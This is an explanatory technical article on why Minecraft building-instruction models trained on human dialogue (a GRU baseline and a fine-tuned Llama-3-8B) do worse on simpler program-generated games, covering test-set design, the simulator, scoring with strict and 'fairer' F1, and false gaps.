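# Why models trained on human dialogue can fail on simpler synthetic instructions, and how to test for it and reduce it

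## The failure and the building task that shows it

A model that learns a task from difficult examples can still fail on easier ones. Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *BAP v2*, showed this in the block-building video game Minecraft. Two models had learned to follow building instructions from the chat logs of human players, and the researchers tested them on simpler games that a program had generated. Both did badly, and on two of the three generated sets, each model scored lower than it did on the human games.

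The failure occurs in both a small recurrent network from 2020 and Llama-3-8B, so it is not limited to one small, old design. Llama-3-8B is an eight-billion-parameter language model that Meta had trained on a large amount of ordinary text before it was used for the Minecraft task.

Jayannavar and colleagues call the behaviour counterintuitive. They compared the human and generated games on fourteen features, including spatial relations, ways of referring to a block and clarity of instructions, and describe the human games as covering everything in the generated games and more on each one. This gives some reason to expect that a model that can follow "good repeat to make a third step" can also follow "put a yellow block behind the orange one", but the comparison doesn't include frequencies. Plain instructions about a single block may be rare in the human games, or may nearly always appear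 alongside other clues.

### Distribution shift, and what "simpler" means

The training distribution is the mix of inputs a model learns from, including how often each kind appears. The test distribution is the mix it is evaluated on. Distribution shift is any difference between the two, even when the test inputs are simpler than the training inputs.

In the Minecraft case, the shift is from human data (dialogues and actions recorded from people) to synthetic data (dialogues and actions that a program generates, here from sentence templates and a simulated world). Llama-3-8B learned the game through fine-tuning, which means further training a general model on examples of one task.

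"Simpler" can mean that an instruction uses simpler language, asks for less work, or is easier for a given model to follow. An instruction can be simpler in one of these senses but not in the others.

The instruction-giver's messages in the human games average only 7.9 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). Some of the generated instructions are longer because they give the size, colour, starting point and direction all at once. The generated instructions are clearer, though, because they always specify what to build.

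A clearly worded synthetic instruction can require more building than a typical turn in the human games. The synthetic games come in three sets: a random-block set with instructions about single blocks, a block-by-block set that builds shapes one or a few blocks at a time, and a whole-shape set in which one instruction calls for an entire row, diagonal or plane. The smallest plane takes six blocks, while a stretch of chat in the human games leads to an average of 4.3 actions.

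We can tell what is easy for a model only from its scores. The random-block set requires the least building, yet Jayannavar and colleagues rank it the most difficult of the three. *Nebula* (Chaturvedi, Thompson and Asher, 2024) reports a similar result for a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B given one-line commands to build basic shapes. The model built a tower for all 504 tower commands but did not build a diamond for any of the 144 diamond commands. Chaturvedi and colleagues suspect that the human games contain very few diamonds.

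### The building game

*Collaborative Dialogue in Minecraft* (Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier, 2019) introduced the Minecraft Collaborative Building Task, a two-player game. The Architect sees a target structure and has to get the Builder, who cannot see it, to copy it. Only the Builder can place or remove blocks, from a stock of 120 in six colours. The players can type to each other in a chat window at any time and in any words. The game ends when the Builder's structure matches the target, regardless of its position in the building area or which way it faces on the ground.

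The Architect is invisible and usually watches from behind the Builder, so "left" in an instruction normally means the Builder's left. Finding that spot requires the Builder pose, which is the Builder's position and the direction it faces.

Forty student volunteers played for about 62 hours over three weeks. The result is the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, with 509 games and 150 different targets of between 6 and 68 blocks. An average game has 30.7 chat messages and 49.5 block movements. (The counts wobble a little in the literature. Chaturvedi and colleagues put the corpus at 547 games, as does *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation for Situated Action Generation* (2024), and the split figures in the 2019 paper itself add up to 519.)

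The building area is a grid 11 cells wide, 11 deep and 9 high, for a total of 1,089 cells. In each cell, the Builder can place a block in one of six colours or remove the block that is there, which gives 7 × 1,089 = 7,623 possible actions. Most of these are unavailable at any given moment because a new block must stand on the ground or touch the side of an existing one. If the Builder later removes the supporting block, its neighbour stays floating, and 53.6% of the targets contain floating blocks.

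Each cell has coordinates, but the players never see them. They use phrases like "left", "on top" and "the same again", while a model has to answer with an exact cell.

### One prediction, from context to blocks

*Learning to execute instructions in a Minecraft dialogue* (Jayannavar, Narayan-Chen and Hockenmaier, 2020) turned the Builder's side of the game into a prediction problem called Builder Action Prediction (BAP). The model receives a human game up to some point and predicts which blocks the human Builder placed or removed next. It cannot ask questions, and its mistakes don't carry over, because each new item starts from what the two humans actually did.

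*BAP v2* represents each item as the tuple (Hᵗ⁻¹, Sᵗ⁻¹, Bᵗ, Dᵗ, Aᵗ, Sᵗ). H is the game history, Sᵗ⁻¹ and Sᵗ are the structures on the board before and after the turn, B is the Builder pose, D is the new dialogue, and A is the Builder's actions. The model has to produce a sequence of actions that turns Sᵗ⁻¹ into Sᵗ.

In a real example, two players are adding a staircase to a V of five yellow blocks that lies flat on the ground. In (x, height, z) coordinates, the first orange step is at (2, 1, 2) and the second is at (1, 2, 2), so each step goes one cell along and one cell up. The second step floats because the Builder stacked it on another orange block, then deleted the lower one when the Architect asked. The Architect then types "good repeat to make a third step".

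That message contains no colour, place or direction. The model has to take the colour from the existing steps and continue their pattern, which leads to (0, 3, 2). It does not need the Builder pose, because the earlier steps already fix the direction. But no block can go into that cell yet, because nothing touches any of its sides. The human Builder first put a temporary orange block at (1, 3, 2), on top of the second step, then placed the third step beside it at (0, 3, 2) and removed the temporary block.

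Those are three actions, but the evaluation counts only net actions, the placements and removals left after dropping any that cancel each other. Here the only net action is placing an orange block at (0, 3, 2). A Builder who had put the temporary block underneath, at (0, 2, 2), would have had the same net action and received the same credit.

The corpus yields 3,709 such items for training, 1,331 for development (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training) and 1,616 for testing. No target structure from the training games appears in the other two sets. Because 3,709 items are few for a neural network, Jayannavar and colleagues (2020) also made altered copies of the training games. They replaced words with synonyms, permuted the six colours throughout the game, including the chat, and rotated the structure and the Builder together. The GRU baseline did best with 14,836 items, four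 times the original number. The 2020 paper calls the copies synthetic data, but each is a human game with its wording, colours or orientation changed. Training on them involves no dialogue from a simulator, so a model trained this way still counts as a human-only model.

### What makes the human games untidy

The staircase item is one of the cleaner ones. The players chat during the building, and one item ends and the next begins wherever someone happened to type.

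In the 2020 paper's example game, the Architect asks for an orange staircase and, after the Builder places one block, adds "so it will look like a v". This message splits the Builder's work into two items, so in the earlier item, the recorded correct response to a request for a whole staircase is a single block.

The Builder's own questions cause the same problem. Chaturvedi and colleagues show a turn in which the Architect wants a yellow block on the right side of a column, level with the third block from the ground. The Builder puts one at ground level, removes it, puts another at height four and asks "there?". The recorded answer ends with those three actions. The Builder then takes four more actions to move the block down to height three and back up again, which leaves the structure unchanged.

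Both players also make mistakes. A Builder who misreads an instruction may misplace a whole run of blocks before the Architect steps in, and an Architect who misreads the target has to take instructions back later. Left and right also cause confusion. *MDC-R* (Madge, Camilleri and colleagues, 2025), which annotates what the players' expressions refer to in about a hundred of the games, quotes an Architect who sends the Builder to the right side of a yellow triangle. The Builder asks, "My right?" and the Architect answers, "Now your left, sorry."

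Much of the language is elliptical, leaving out what the listener can fill in. Narayan-Chen and colleagues give "two more in the same direction" and "one up" as examples. Architects also save effort by naming shapes. One described a structure as "either a chicken or a gun turret". Another said they would call a certain shape "r-windows" from then on, then gave instructions about the blue r-window. A model given only the most recent chat may not have the definition.

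And some instructions don't contain enough information to act on. In *BAP v2*, Jayannavar and colleagues describe an Architect who asks for a rectangle "to the right of that" without giving its size, colour, orientation or distance. People often start building anyway. After annotators reviewed the 1,616 test items, the researchers discarded 418, about a quarter, because the context did not make clear what to build or where. Nobody filtered the training items this way. They come from the same kind of game, so presumably a similar share of them rewards a model for matching an answer that its input does not determine.

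The generated games have none of this. The players take strict turns, the Builder never makes mistakes, and clarification questions are only about details that the program left out on purpose.

### The GRU baseline and Nebula

The smaller of the two models is the GRU baseline of 2020. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a network that takes in a sequence piece by piece and carries a running summary forward. Here it reads the chat since the Builder's last-but-one run of actions, together with the last run itself, in which each action appears only as a type and a colour. A second network, a convolutional one, which represents each cell by way of its neighbours, reads the three-dimensional grid. Every cell comes with eleven numbers:

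- seven for what the cell holds (one of six colours, or nothing);
- one for how recently the Builder changed it, counting back five actions;
- three for where it lies as seen from the Builder pose.

The model then predicts one action at a time, updating the grid after each, until it predicts a stop token. It learned the physical rules of the game well. Fewer than 1% of its action sequences included an impossible move, even when the software did not prevent one. It had far more trouble choosing the exact cell.

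Nebula is the Llama-3-8B model that Chaturvedi and colleagues fine-tuned on the human games with QLoRA, which keeps a compressed copy of the original model fixed and trains a small number of added parameters. Its input is text only, consisting of the entire conversation so far interleaved with every action, and its output is a list of lines such as "place orange 0 3 2". The input therefore includes the sentence that introduced "r-windows", which the GRU baseline may lack.

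Unlike the GRU baseline, Nebula does not receive the Builder's pose or a list of the blocks currently standing. Without that list, it has to work out the state of the board from the log of placements and removals. Jayannavar and colleagues later added both the pose and the list to the input of their own fine-tuned Llama, Llama-CRAFTS.

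## Building a simple test set

When a model gets the staircase item wrong, its score doesn't show whether it missed the colour, the direction of the pattern or the need for a temporary block. Simpler items can test these skills separately, but they have to stay within the task the model learned. Otherwise a low score may only mean that the model wasn't trained on that kind of input.

### Tests of one skill at a time

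Programmers write unit tests, small checks that each exercise one piece of a program. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to language models with a method called CheckList. Its most basic component is the minimum functionality test, a set of short examples with known answers that all target one behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend it for catching models that use shortcuts to handle complex inputs without having mastered the skill.

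Filling the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" with every combination of words from three lists produces many test sentences, such as "I didn't love the food". Many are needed because a model may handle "didn't" but fail on "can't say I". In 2019, Google's commercial service for rating sentiment got 76.4% of the sentences from this template wrong. RoBERTa, a language model from the same year, was 91.3% accurate at spotting duplicate questions after fine-tuning, but it failed on 78% of non-duplicate pairs such as "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?"

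A simple test item can also fall outside the task a model was trained on. Two models were fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled only positive or negative. They then failed on 94.6% and 81.8% of sentences like "The company is Australian", for which the correct answer was "neutral". A prediction counted as neutral if the model's probability for "positive" was between one third and two thirds, but SST-2 has no neutral examples from which the models could learn this. These failure rates are therefore weak evidence of whether the models can handle short sentences.

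In a user study, practitioners who had CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) names CheckList as a forerunner and applies the same approach to current language-model products. It treats the tests as a lasting part of the system rather than something to improvise at the end of a project. Its protocol combines fixed validators, comparison with reference answers, human judgement and grading by another language model. Model graders have known biases, such as scoring long answers higher. A Minecraft test doesn't need a model grader, because the answer is a set of coloured blocks in particular cells.

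### How the simulator makes an item

Jayannavar and colleagues wrote a program that plays both the Architect and the Builder. Each pass through its five steps adds one item in the same format as the human games. The program repeats the steps until the target is complete or, in the random-block set, until the game reaches a randomly chosen number of turns.

1. The program plans the next blocks. It decides what to place or remove, and usually picks a reference block, an existing block from which the instruction will give directions. In the random-block set, the first four actions are always placements, and after that 90% are placements and 10% are removals. Each new block gets a random colour and goes into a random free cell that shares a face or an edge with a block already standing.

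2. It samples the Builder pose. From all the positions with a clear view of the reference block, it picks one at random. It then works out the yaw (the horizontal direction of the gaze) and the pitch (its tilt up or down) that would point the Builder straight at the block. The actual angles come from normal distributions centred on those values, so the Builder faces roughly the right way without staring at the block.

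3. It fills a template to make the dialogue. Most instructions are complete. Occasionally the program leaves out a detail, such as the colour, so that the Builder asks "What color?" and the Architect supplies it. The missing detail is therefore always in the dialogue before the Builder acts.

4. It generates the actions, including any temporary blocks that have to hold up a floating one.

5. With a low probability, it adds a confirmation from the Builder, such as "done!"

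In Step 3, the program also names the reference block, using the first of three rules that applies. If the Builder has just placed or removed that block, the program calls it "the last block you added" or something similar, though after a placement it sometimes omits the phrase. If no other block has the same colour, the program identifies the block by colour, as in "the red block". If several blocks share the colour, it adds the position, as in "the leftmost red block".

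The program chooses the cell first and derives the instruction from it, while the model has to do the reverse. The reference answer therefore doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the instruction, as long as the geometry is right.

### To the left of the red block

Suppose a single red block stands at (0, 1, 0), with coordinates in the order (x, height, z), and the Architect asks for a block "to the left of the red block". The program decides what counts as left by converting cells into perspective coordinates, which measure the world from the Builder's position and gaze:

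(x′, y′, z′) = P · Y · (x − x_B, y − y_B, z − z_B)

Here (x_B, y_B, z_B) is the Builder's position, Y is a rotation for the yaw γ, and P is a rotation for the pitch. The pitch rotation leaves x′ alone, so for left and right we need only the first row of Y:

x′ = cos γ · (x − x_B) − sin γ · (z − z_B)

The program compares the new cell with the reference block. If we subtract one x′ from the other, the Builder's position cancels out:

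Δx′ = cos γ · Δx − sin γ · Δz

It uses "left" or "right" when the difference in x′ is larger than the difference in z′. A positive Δx′ means left and a negative one means right.

At yaw 0, cos γ is 1 and sin γ is 0, so Δx′ = Δx. The cell (1, 1, 0) has Δx = 1, so it is to the left of the red block. At yaw 180, cos γ is −1 and sin γ is 0, so Δx′ = −Δx. The cell (1, 1, 0) now has Δx′ = −1 and is to the right of the block, so the correct answer is (−1, 1, 0), which has Δx′ = 1.

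| Builder's yaw | Δx′ for (1, 1, 0) | Δx′ for (−1, 1, 0) | Cell "to the left of the red block" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | −1 | (1, 1, 0) |
| 180° | −1 | +1 | (−1, 1, 0) |

The sentence and the board are identical in both cases. A model that doesn't receive the pose gets the same input both times, so if it always picks its most likely answer, it will be wrong at least once. Better language understanding can't fix this, because the text doesn't include the pose.

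Anyone who rebuilds the simulator should check the formula at other angles, because two of the printed equations are inconsistent about the sign of the yaw. For a block one cell away from the Builder along x and one along z, at the Builder's own height, the equation for aiming the Builder at the block gives a yaw of −45°. Using −45° in the rotation puts the block at x′ = 1.41 and z′ = 0, directly to the Builder's left, although the Builder is looking straight at it. Reversing the sign puts it at x′ = 0 and z′ = 1.41, which is straight ahead. The error may exist only in the write-up, but in a working generator it would swap left and right whenever the Builder faced along the x-axis, and a model that had learned the human usage would have correct answers marked wrong. Checking one item by hand at a yaw of 90° can expose the mistake. Yaws of 0° and 180° can't, because sin γ is zero at both.

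The same example works for the other two kinds of test in CheckList. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should change the answer predictably. Here, turning the Builder around should move the new block to the opposite side. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the answer. If the reference block becomes blue both on the board and in the instruction, the new block should still go in the same cell. A model that fails the first test but passes the second probably isn't using the Builder's pose or was never given it.

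### Three kinds of simple game

The three synthetic sets use the same steps for the pose, the actions and the confirmation, but differ in what is built and how the Architect describes it.

| | Random-block set | Block-by-block set | Whole-shape set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Whatever is standing when the game ends | Three shapes, drawn from six types | Two shapes, drawn from three types |
| One instruction | Place or remove one block | Place one block, or several of one colour in a line | Build an entire shape |
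| Spatial relations | One or two directions from a reference block | One or two directions from a reference block | Up to three directions to the starting cell, plus a direction relative to the Builder |
| Reference expression | Any block, by colour, position or recency | Mainly the last block placed | The last block of the previous shape |
| Example | "to the right of the bottom-most red block" | "now, place two red blocks behind the last block" | "add a five block long red line", "going to the left of you" |

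The six shape types are rows, diagonals, planes, T-shapes, L-shapes and U-shapes. The whole-shape set uses only the first three, which keeps its sentences manageable. Every target must have at least one block on the ground and be connected, with each block sharing a face or an edge with another.

A relation can use one direction, such as "behind", or combine two, such as "top right". Combining three takes a longer phrase, such as "one to the left, one above, and one block behind". Around any reference block, there are 6 single directions, 12 pairs and 8 triples.

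In the block-by-block set, the simulated Architect finishes one shape before starting the next. It prefers a next block that is close to the last one and has the same colour. If more blocks of that colour continue in the same direction, a single instruction covers them all. A model can follow many of these instructions by finding the last block in the action log and counting from there.

The random-block set gives a model fewer clues, because the reference block can be anywhere on the board and the structure has no pattern that suggests where the next block belongs. To follow "to the right of the bottom-most red block", a model has to compare the heights of all the red blocks and then work out which side is right from the Builder's point of view. This may be why the set was the hardest even though its instructions were the smallest.

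In the whole-shape set, a model has to find the starting cell, interpret the orientation from the Builder's point of view and fill in the whole shape. Shape names also vary, so a vertical row may be called a "column", "pillar" or "tower", a vertical plane a "wall", and a vertical diagonal a "staircase". The simulated Builder works row by row, column by column or in a zigzag, but the order does not change the net actions.

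The sets differ in several ways, so a higher score on one doesn't show which skill accounts for the difference. Compared with the random-block set, the whole-shape set has larger answers, different reference expressions and more kinds of relation. To find out whether "bottom-most" is the problem, a tester would need a minimum functionality test that changes only that phrase and keeps the board, the pose and the number of blocks the same.

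The sets also leave out much of what people say while they build. Human Architects use relations like "parallel", "symmetrical" and "hanging". They often ask the Builder to copy an existing part, whereas the generated instructions always specify the blocks or name a basic shape. For a floating block, some people explain each temporary support, but the generated instructions only use the word "floating" and leave the rest to the Builder. Human Builders also suggest ideas, report progress and continue a pattern without waiting for the next instruction. A model could therefore do well on all three sets and still work poorly with a person.

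### Templates or a language model

Jayannavar and colleagues decided against using a large language model (LLM) to write the dialogue, although it could produce more variety than templates, which give a narrow range of wording. They argue that LLMs struggle to generate the world that a conversation is about and to keep track of changes in it. Building a pipeline that works around this takes elaborate planning for the particular task, and people still have to check the results.

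An early trial with the same building game fits their argument. In *Large Language Models as Minecraft Agents*, Madge and Poesio (2024) had GPT-4 play the Architect with targets from the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus. It gave accurate instructions for a simple structure. With a complex one, it struggled to start and reached the target only after repeated exchanges, revising its instruction each time the Builder carried it out. These are illustrated examples with no measured success rate, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

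*TESS* (2026), a paper on planning for agents that act in a physical or simulated space, describes a newer design in which an LLM writes the simulator. The LLM produces a Python function for each type of action, and ordinary code then updates the world. Asking the LLM to predict every change would have been expensive and prone to invented results. *BAP v2* raises a similar objection.

Other projects do use an LLM to track the state of the world. In *Simulate to Generalize* (2026), an LLM simulates the software that an agent calls, keeping track of changes and returning responses that match. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) uses a separate LLM that takes no part in the conversation. Both generate data for assistants that use software tools, where the state consists of things like account balances and customer records. The LLM therefore doesn't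 need spatial reasoning, such as working out which cell lies behind a floating block from a particular angle.

For a Minecraft test set, it makes sense to have a program simulate the world and compute the reference answers, since the rules for placing and removing blocks are short enough to write by hand. Errors also matter more in a test set than in training data, where a few wrong answers are just noise, because each wrong reference answer causes a correct response to be marked wrong. An LLM could still reword the templates, but someone would have to check that the meaning stays the same. If "to the left of the red block" becomes "next to the red block", four cells at ground level are correct instead of one.

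### How closely to imitate the human games

A simple test doesn't need a simulated conversation. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested Nebula with single instructions about shapes and locations. Jayannavar and colleagues object that these tests leave out too much. There is no dialogue or history, the board holds at most one shape, and "left" and "right" can't occur because the Builder has no pose. They doubt that we can learn much about the full task from the results.

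Bare instructions make faults easier to diagnose. If a model can't build a diamond on an empty board, neither a misread history nor a missing pose can be the cause. But a model trained on long game logs might fail because a single line is an unfamiliar format. A simulated game looks more like the training data, but it leaves more possible explanations for a mistake. Testing the same instruction both alone and inside a game gives some of the advantages of each.

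A test set can also keep the human conversation and simplify only the request. Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026) did this in *Frame of Reference* to test whether models can work out what people mean by phrases like "the second house that I visited". Such phrases are rare in ordinary dialogue. In one collection of 5,131 utterances, they found only five that identified something by its place in time. So they took real dialogues and wrote 400 questions to go at the end, 100 for each of four kinds of reference. They chose dialogues that mention several things of the same type, such as several sofas, so that matching a keyword wouldn't be enough. People who took the test scored 87.5%, which is a more realistic benchmark for a model than 100%.

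Each item in a Minecraft version could be a human game stopped partway through, followed by one plain instruction with a single correct answer. The history would be as messy as the training data, and only the instruction would be simpler. If a model trained only on human games did well on these items but badly on fully simulated games, the plain instructions alone couldn't explain its failures.

### Keeping some targets and templates back

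Jayannavar and colleagues split each synthetic set by target structure, so no target in the training games appears in the test games. The test portions contain 1,089 random-block items, 1,181 block-by-block items and 1,000 whole-shape items. The split matters once someone trains on part of the synthetic data, but not for a model trained only on human dialogue, which hasn't seen any of these games.

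Even then, new target structures offer limited protection, because random structures would hardly ever repeat anyway, and the same request, such as putting a yellow block behind an orange one, can appear in any of them. The researchers describe no similar split for the templates. If training and test games share templates, a model can score well by learning a few dozen sentence patterns and still fail when the same request is worded differently.

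*CrafText Benchmark* (Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues, 2025) has 3,924 instructions, using 3,423 different words, for an agent in a game-like world. It measures separately how well the agent copes with new phrasings and with changed task set-ups. A block-building test could do the same by using some templates, and perhaps one shape such as the U, only in the test games. The tester has to choose these before generating any training data, so that the model doesn't see them in training.

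## Measuring the gap and ruling out false ones

To compare a model's scores on human and generated games, a tester needs a scoring rule that suits both. The 2020 rule accepts exactly one answer per item. That usually works when the board already has blocks and the instruction describes a position relative to them. It often fails on an empty board, where the Builder may be free to start almost anywhere.

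### Strict F1

Scoring compares sets of net actions, so their order doesn't matter. The number of net actions in a turn is also the distance between the structures before and after that turn.

If M is the model's set of net actions and H is the human Builder's, then:

precision P = |M ∩ H| / |M|

recall R = |M ∩ H| / |H|

strict F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2|M ∩ H| / (|M| + |H|)

An action belongs to both sets only if its type, colour and cell all match. Extra blocks lower precision, and missing blocks lower recall. If the correct answer is one block and the model places that block plus an extra one, precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/3.

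Jayannavar and colleagues add up the matches and set sizes over the whole test set, then compute a single F1, which is called micro-averaging. A turn with eight blocks therefore counts for more than a turn with one. The choice of averaging hardly matters on the human games, where the GRU baseline scores 27.3 out of 100 with micro-averaging and 28.1 with macro-averaging, which gives every item equal weight.

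### A correct row that scores zero

Suppose the board is empty and the Architect types "make a row of three red blocks". The human Builder fills (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0). The model fills (−3, 1, 2), (−3, 1, 3) and (−3, 1, 4). Both rows follow the instruction, but they share no cells, so strict F1 is 2 × 0 / (3 + 3) = 0.

Fairer F1 first moves the model's structure to where it fits the reference best. It can slide the structure horizontally and turn it in steps of 90° about a vertical axis, as long as it stays inside the building area. If S_M is the model's structure, S_H is the human's and Δ is the distance between two structures, the best move is:

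a* = argmin over a of Δ(a(S_M), S_H)

The score is then the strict F1 of the moved actions. In the example, a quarter turn takes each (x, z) to (z, −x), which puts the row at (2, 1, 3), (3, 1, 3) and (4, 1, 3). Sliding it by −2 along x and −3 along z puts it on the human's row, so fairer F1 is 2 × 3 / (3 + 3) = 1.

Other answers to the same instruction show what the rule does and doesn't accept:

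| Model's answer | Strict F1 | Fairer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three red blocks in a row, elsewhere | 0 | 1 |
| The same row, one cell further along | 0.67 | 1 |
| Four red blocks in a row, elsewhere | 0 | 0.86 |
| A tower of three red blocks, elsewhere | 0 | 0.33 |
| Three blue blocks in a row | 0 | 0 |

The alignment step applies only to items whose instruction leaves the placement open. In the human test set, annotators identified 84 such items, all on empty boards. In the three synthetic sets, Jayannavar and colleagues apply the step to every item that starts from an empty board. All other items still get strict F1.

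Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that a model told to build "in a corner" scores zero under strict F1 if it picks a different corner from the human. Aligning the two structures before scoring fixes that, but it can be too generous, because a model would also get full credit for building in the middle of the board.

### The cleaned human test set

One author and ten computer science students reviewed the 1,616 human test items by hand, taking each game in order so that later messages couldn't influence them. For each item, they decided whether the context made clear what to build, and then whether the human Builder had built it. Two students judged every item that already had blocks on the board, and the author settled their disagreements. The author judged the empty-board items alone.

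Jayannavar and colleagues then removed 461 items: the 418 with unclear contexts and 43 in which the Builder had made a mistake that they couldn't repair. In another 149, a correct structure followed soon after the mistake, so they replaced the recorded answer with that structure. In one example, the Architect asks for two red bricks next to the top of "that column", then has to add "the column of red bricks". The removals left 1,155 items, of which 1,071 have one right answer and 84 have several.

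Two unchanged models scored higher on the cleaned test set with fairer F1 than on the old test set with strict F1. The GRU baseline rose from 21.2 to 27.3, and the published Nebula rose from 39.2 to 50.1.

Errors in the human test set can therefore hide the failure on simple games. The GRU baseline scores 19.1 on the whole-shape set, close to 21.2 but well below 27.3.

### Two ways to measure the gap

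The table gives fairer F1 for models trained only on human games, along with matched-training scores from the same GRU design trained on the same kind of data as the test set. The last column is the human-only GRU's score as a share of the matched-training score.

| Test set | Nebula, human-only | GRU, human-only | GRU, matched training | GRU ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 47.0 | 27.3 | 27.3 | |
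| Block-by-block | 49.5 | 35.2 | 83.9 | 42% |
| Whole-shape | 31.9 | 19.1 | 75.4 | 25% |
| Random-block | 33.3 | 12.4 | 64.4 | 19% |

The human-only GRU scores lower on the whole-shape and random-block sets than on human games, but higher on the block-by-block set. On all three sets, it scores far below the same design with matched training. Both comparisons are necessary because the block-by-block score of 35.2 is higher than the 27.3 on human games, but less than half of what matched training can achieve.

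The matched-training networks didn't simply have more data. The human-only GRU trained on 14,836 items, counting the altered copies, while the block-by-block network trained on 9,890 and the whole-shape network on 11,868. Only the random-block network had slightly more, with 15,825.

However, the ratios don't measure how much of the building skill carried over. The matched-training networks were also trained on the simulator's phrasing, so part of their advantage may come from familiar wording. A matched-training score also isn't the highest possible score. The program has the correct answer to every item it generates, so a perfect model should score close to 100.

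The mix of items also affects the comparison. Each whole-shape game has two instructions, one per shape, so half of its items start from an empty board. On the human games, the GRU scores 53.2 on empty-board items and 24.2 on the rest. With the same scores on each kind of item, it would get about 39 on the whole-shape games, roughly twice its real score. A network that built every first shape correctly and put every second one in the wrong place would score about 50. So the GRU must get many of the first shapes wrong, even though the scoring ignores where they are and which way they point.

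Jayannavar and colleagues produced the Nebula scores in the table by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, again on the human games. Nebula does far better than the GRU on human games, but it scores about 14 or 15 points lower on the random-block and whole-shape sets than on the human games. They report no Llama trained on synthetic data alone, so Nebula's score with matched training is unknown. The much smaller GRU beats Nebula by 31 to 44 points after training on the matching synthetic set, so a network can learn these games. Llama's score after the same training can't be inferred from this, because the two models receive different inputs.

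An earlier version of *BAP v2* includes a third design, which replaces the GRU's text reader with BERT, a language model from 2018, and its action generator with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. After training on human games, it scored 23.0 on those games, 29.1 on the block-by-block set, 17.8 on the whole-shape set and 12.0 on the random-block set. The GRU shows the same pattern, but the two designs share the network that processes the board, so this isn't fully independent evidence.

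### Nebula's results on one-line commands

Chaturvedi and colleagues used no reference answers in their own tests of Nebula. They wrote 1,368 instructions for an empty board, ranging from "Build a 3 × 3 red square" to versions that also give an orientation and a location. Small functions check whether the result has the right properties. For a tower, all the blocks must have the same x and z, and their heights must run 1, 2, 3 and so on. A tower "in a corner" can be in any of the four corners.

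The functions check size and location only when the shape is correct, so the size and location figures below leave out the failed shapes.

| Shape | Instructions | Nebula: right shape | Of those, right size | Of those with a location, right place | GRU: right shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | 504 | 100% | 100% | 56% | 75.6% |
| Row | 168 | 100% | 100% | 30% | 97.6% |
| Diagonal | 168 | 78.6% | 95% | 2% | 0% |
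| Rectangle | 140 | 39.6% | 12% | 7% | 0% |
| Square | 216 | 59.3% | 96% | 26% | 0% |
| Cube | 24 | 58.3% | 85% | 37% | 0% |
| Diamond | 144 | 0% | | | 0% |
| All | 1,368 | 73.0% | | 38% | 39.8% |

(Two of the published figures don't add up. The shape counts come to 1,364, and 144 rectangles would fit both the total and the percentage better than 140. The paper also gives 83% as the overall size accuracy, while its own rows imply about 94%.)

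Nebula's 73% depends heavily on the choice of instructions, since about half ask for towers or rows. If all seven shapes had equal weight, it would score 62%. Its results for rectangles are worse than its score in the shape column, because only about one rectangle instruction in twenty led to a rectangle of the right size. It always got the colour right. When the instructions for correct squares and rectangles specified an orientation, it got that right 86% of the time.

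The GRU built only towers and rows, and just 20.5% of the towers and 16.6% of the rows were the right length. The requested lengths ran from three to nine blocks, so a network that always built the same length would be right about 14% of the time. The GRU put none of its towers in the requested place.

In a second test, the board already holds one correct shape, and the instruction is to add or remove a single block, as in "place a blue block on top of that".

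| Instruction | Items | Nebula | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place on top of the shape | 178 | 74.2% | 60.1% |
| Place to the side of it | 154 | 98.1% | 66.2% |
| Place touching it | 176 | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Place not touching it | 187 | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Remove any block | 234 | 95.3% | 88.5% |
| Remove the block just placed | 216 | 95.3% | 14.8% |
| Remove the top block | 44 | 100% | 2.3% |
| Remove the bottom block | 65 | 100% | 35.4% |
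| Remove the centre block | 56 | 60.7% | 16.1% |
| Remove a corner block | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Remove an end block | 56 | 96.4% | 73.2% |
| All | 1,368 | 80.4% | 50.9% |

The results for "touching" and "not touching" should be interpreted together, because a model that put every new block against the existing shape, whatever the instruction said, would get 100% on "touching" and 0% on "not touching". Both models come close to that, so Nebula's 99.4% on "touching" is poor evidence that it understands the word.

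Most of Nebula's failures with "on top of" came from placing several blocks instead of one. When Chaturvedi and colleagues accepted extra blocks, provided all were on top, Nebula's accuracy rose from 74.2% to 97.2%. Under F1, an answer with one right block and one extra would have earned partial credit.

These percentages can't be compared with Nebula's F1 on human games because the scoring is different. There is also no model trained only on these commands to show what a good score would be. The tests are more useful for finding which requests fail, such as diamonds and "not touching", than for measuring the gap.

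### False gaps

A low score on simple games can come from the test itself, for example when an instruction has more than one right answer. Fairer F1 handles this when the board is empty, but the simulator can also produce such instructions later in a game.

The red block is again at (0, 1, 0), and the instruction is to build to its left. The Builder has a yaw of 45° and is looking down at 30°. For the cell (1, 1, 0), the left–right difference is cos 45° = 0.71 and the front–back difference is cos 30° × sin 45° = 0.61, so the program uses "left". The differences for (0, 1, −1) have the same sizes, and both cells are on the Builder's left, so both are "to the left of the red block" under the published rule, but only one matches the reference answer.

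A tester can find ambiguous instructions by checking every free cell against the simulator's rule and flagging any instruction that fits more than one cell. These instructions are unlikely to explain the GRU's results, because the matched-training networks were tested on the same items and scored far higher.

A limit on output length can also create a gap. The 2020 GRU baseline stopped after at most 10 actions, while the *BAP v2* experiments allow 20. With a limit of 10, a model could place only 10 blocks of a 16-block wall, so its F1 could not exceed 2 × 10 / (10 + 16) = 0.77. Temporary blocks lower that maximum further, since placing a single floating block can take three actions.

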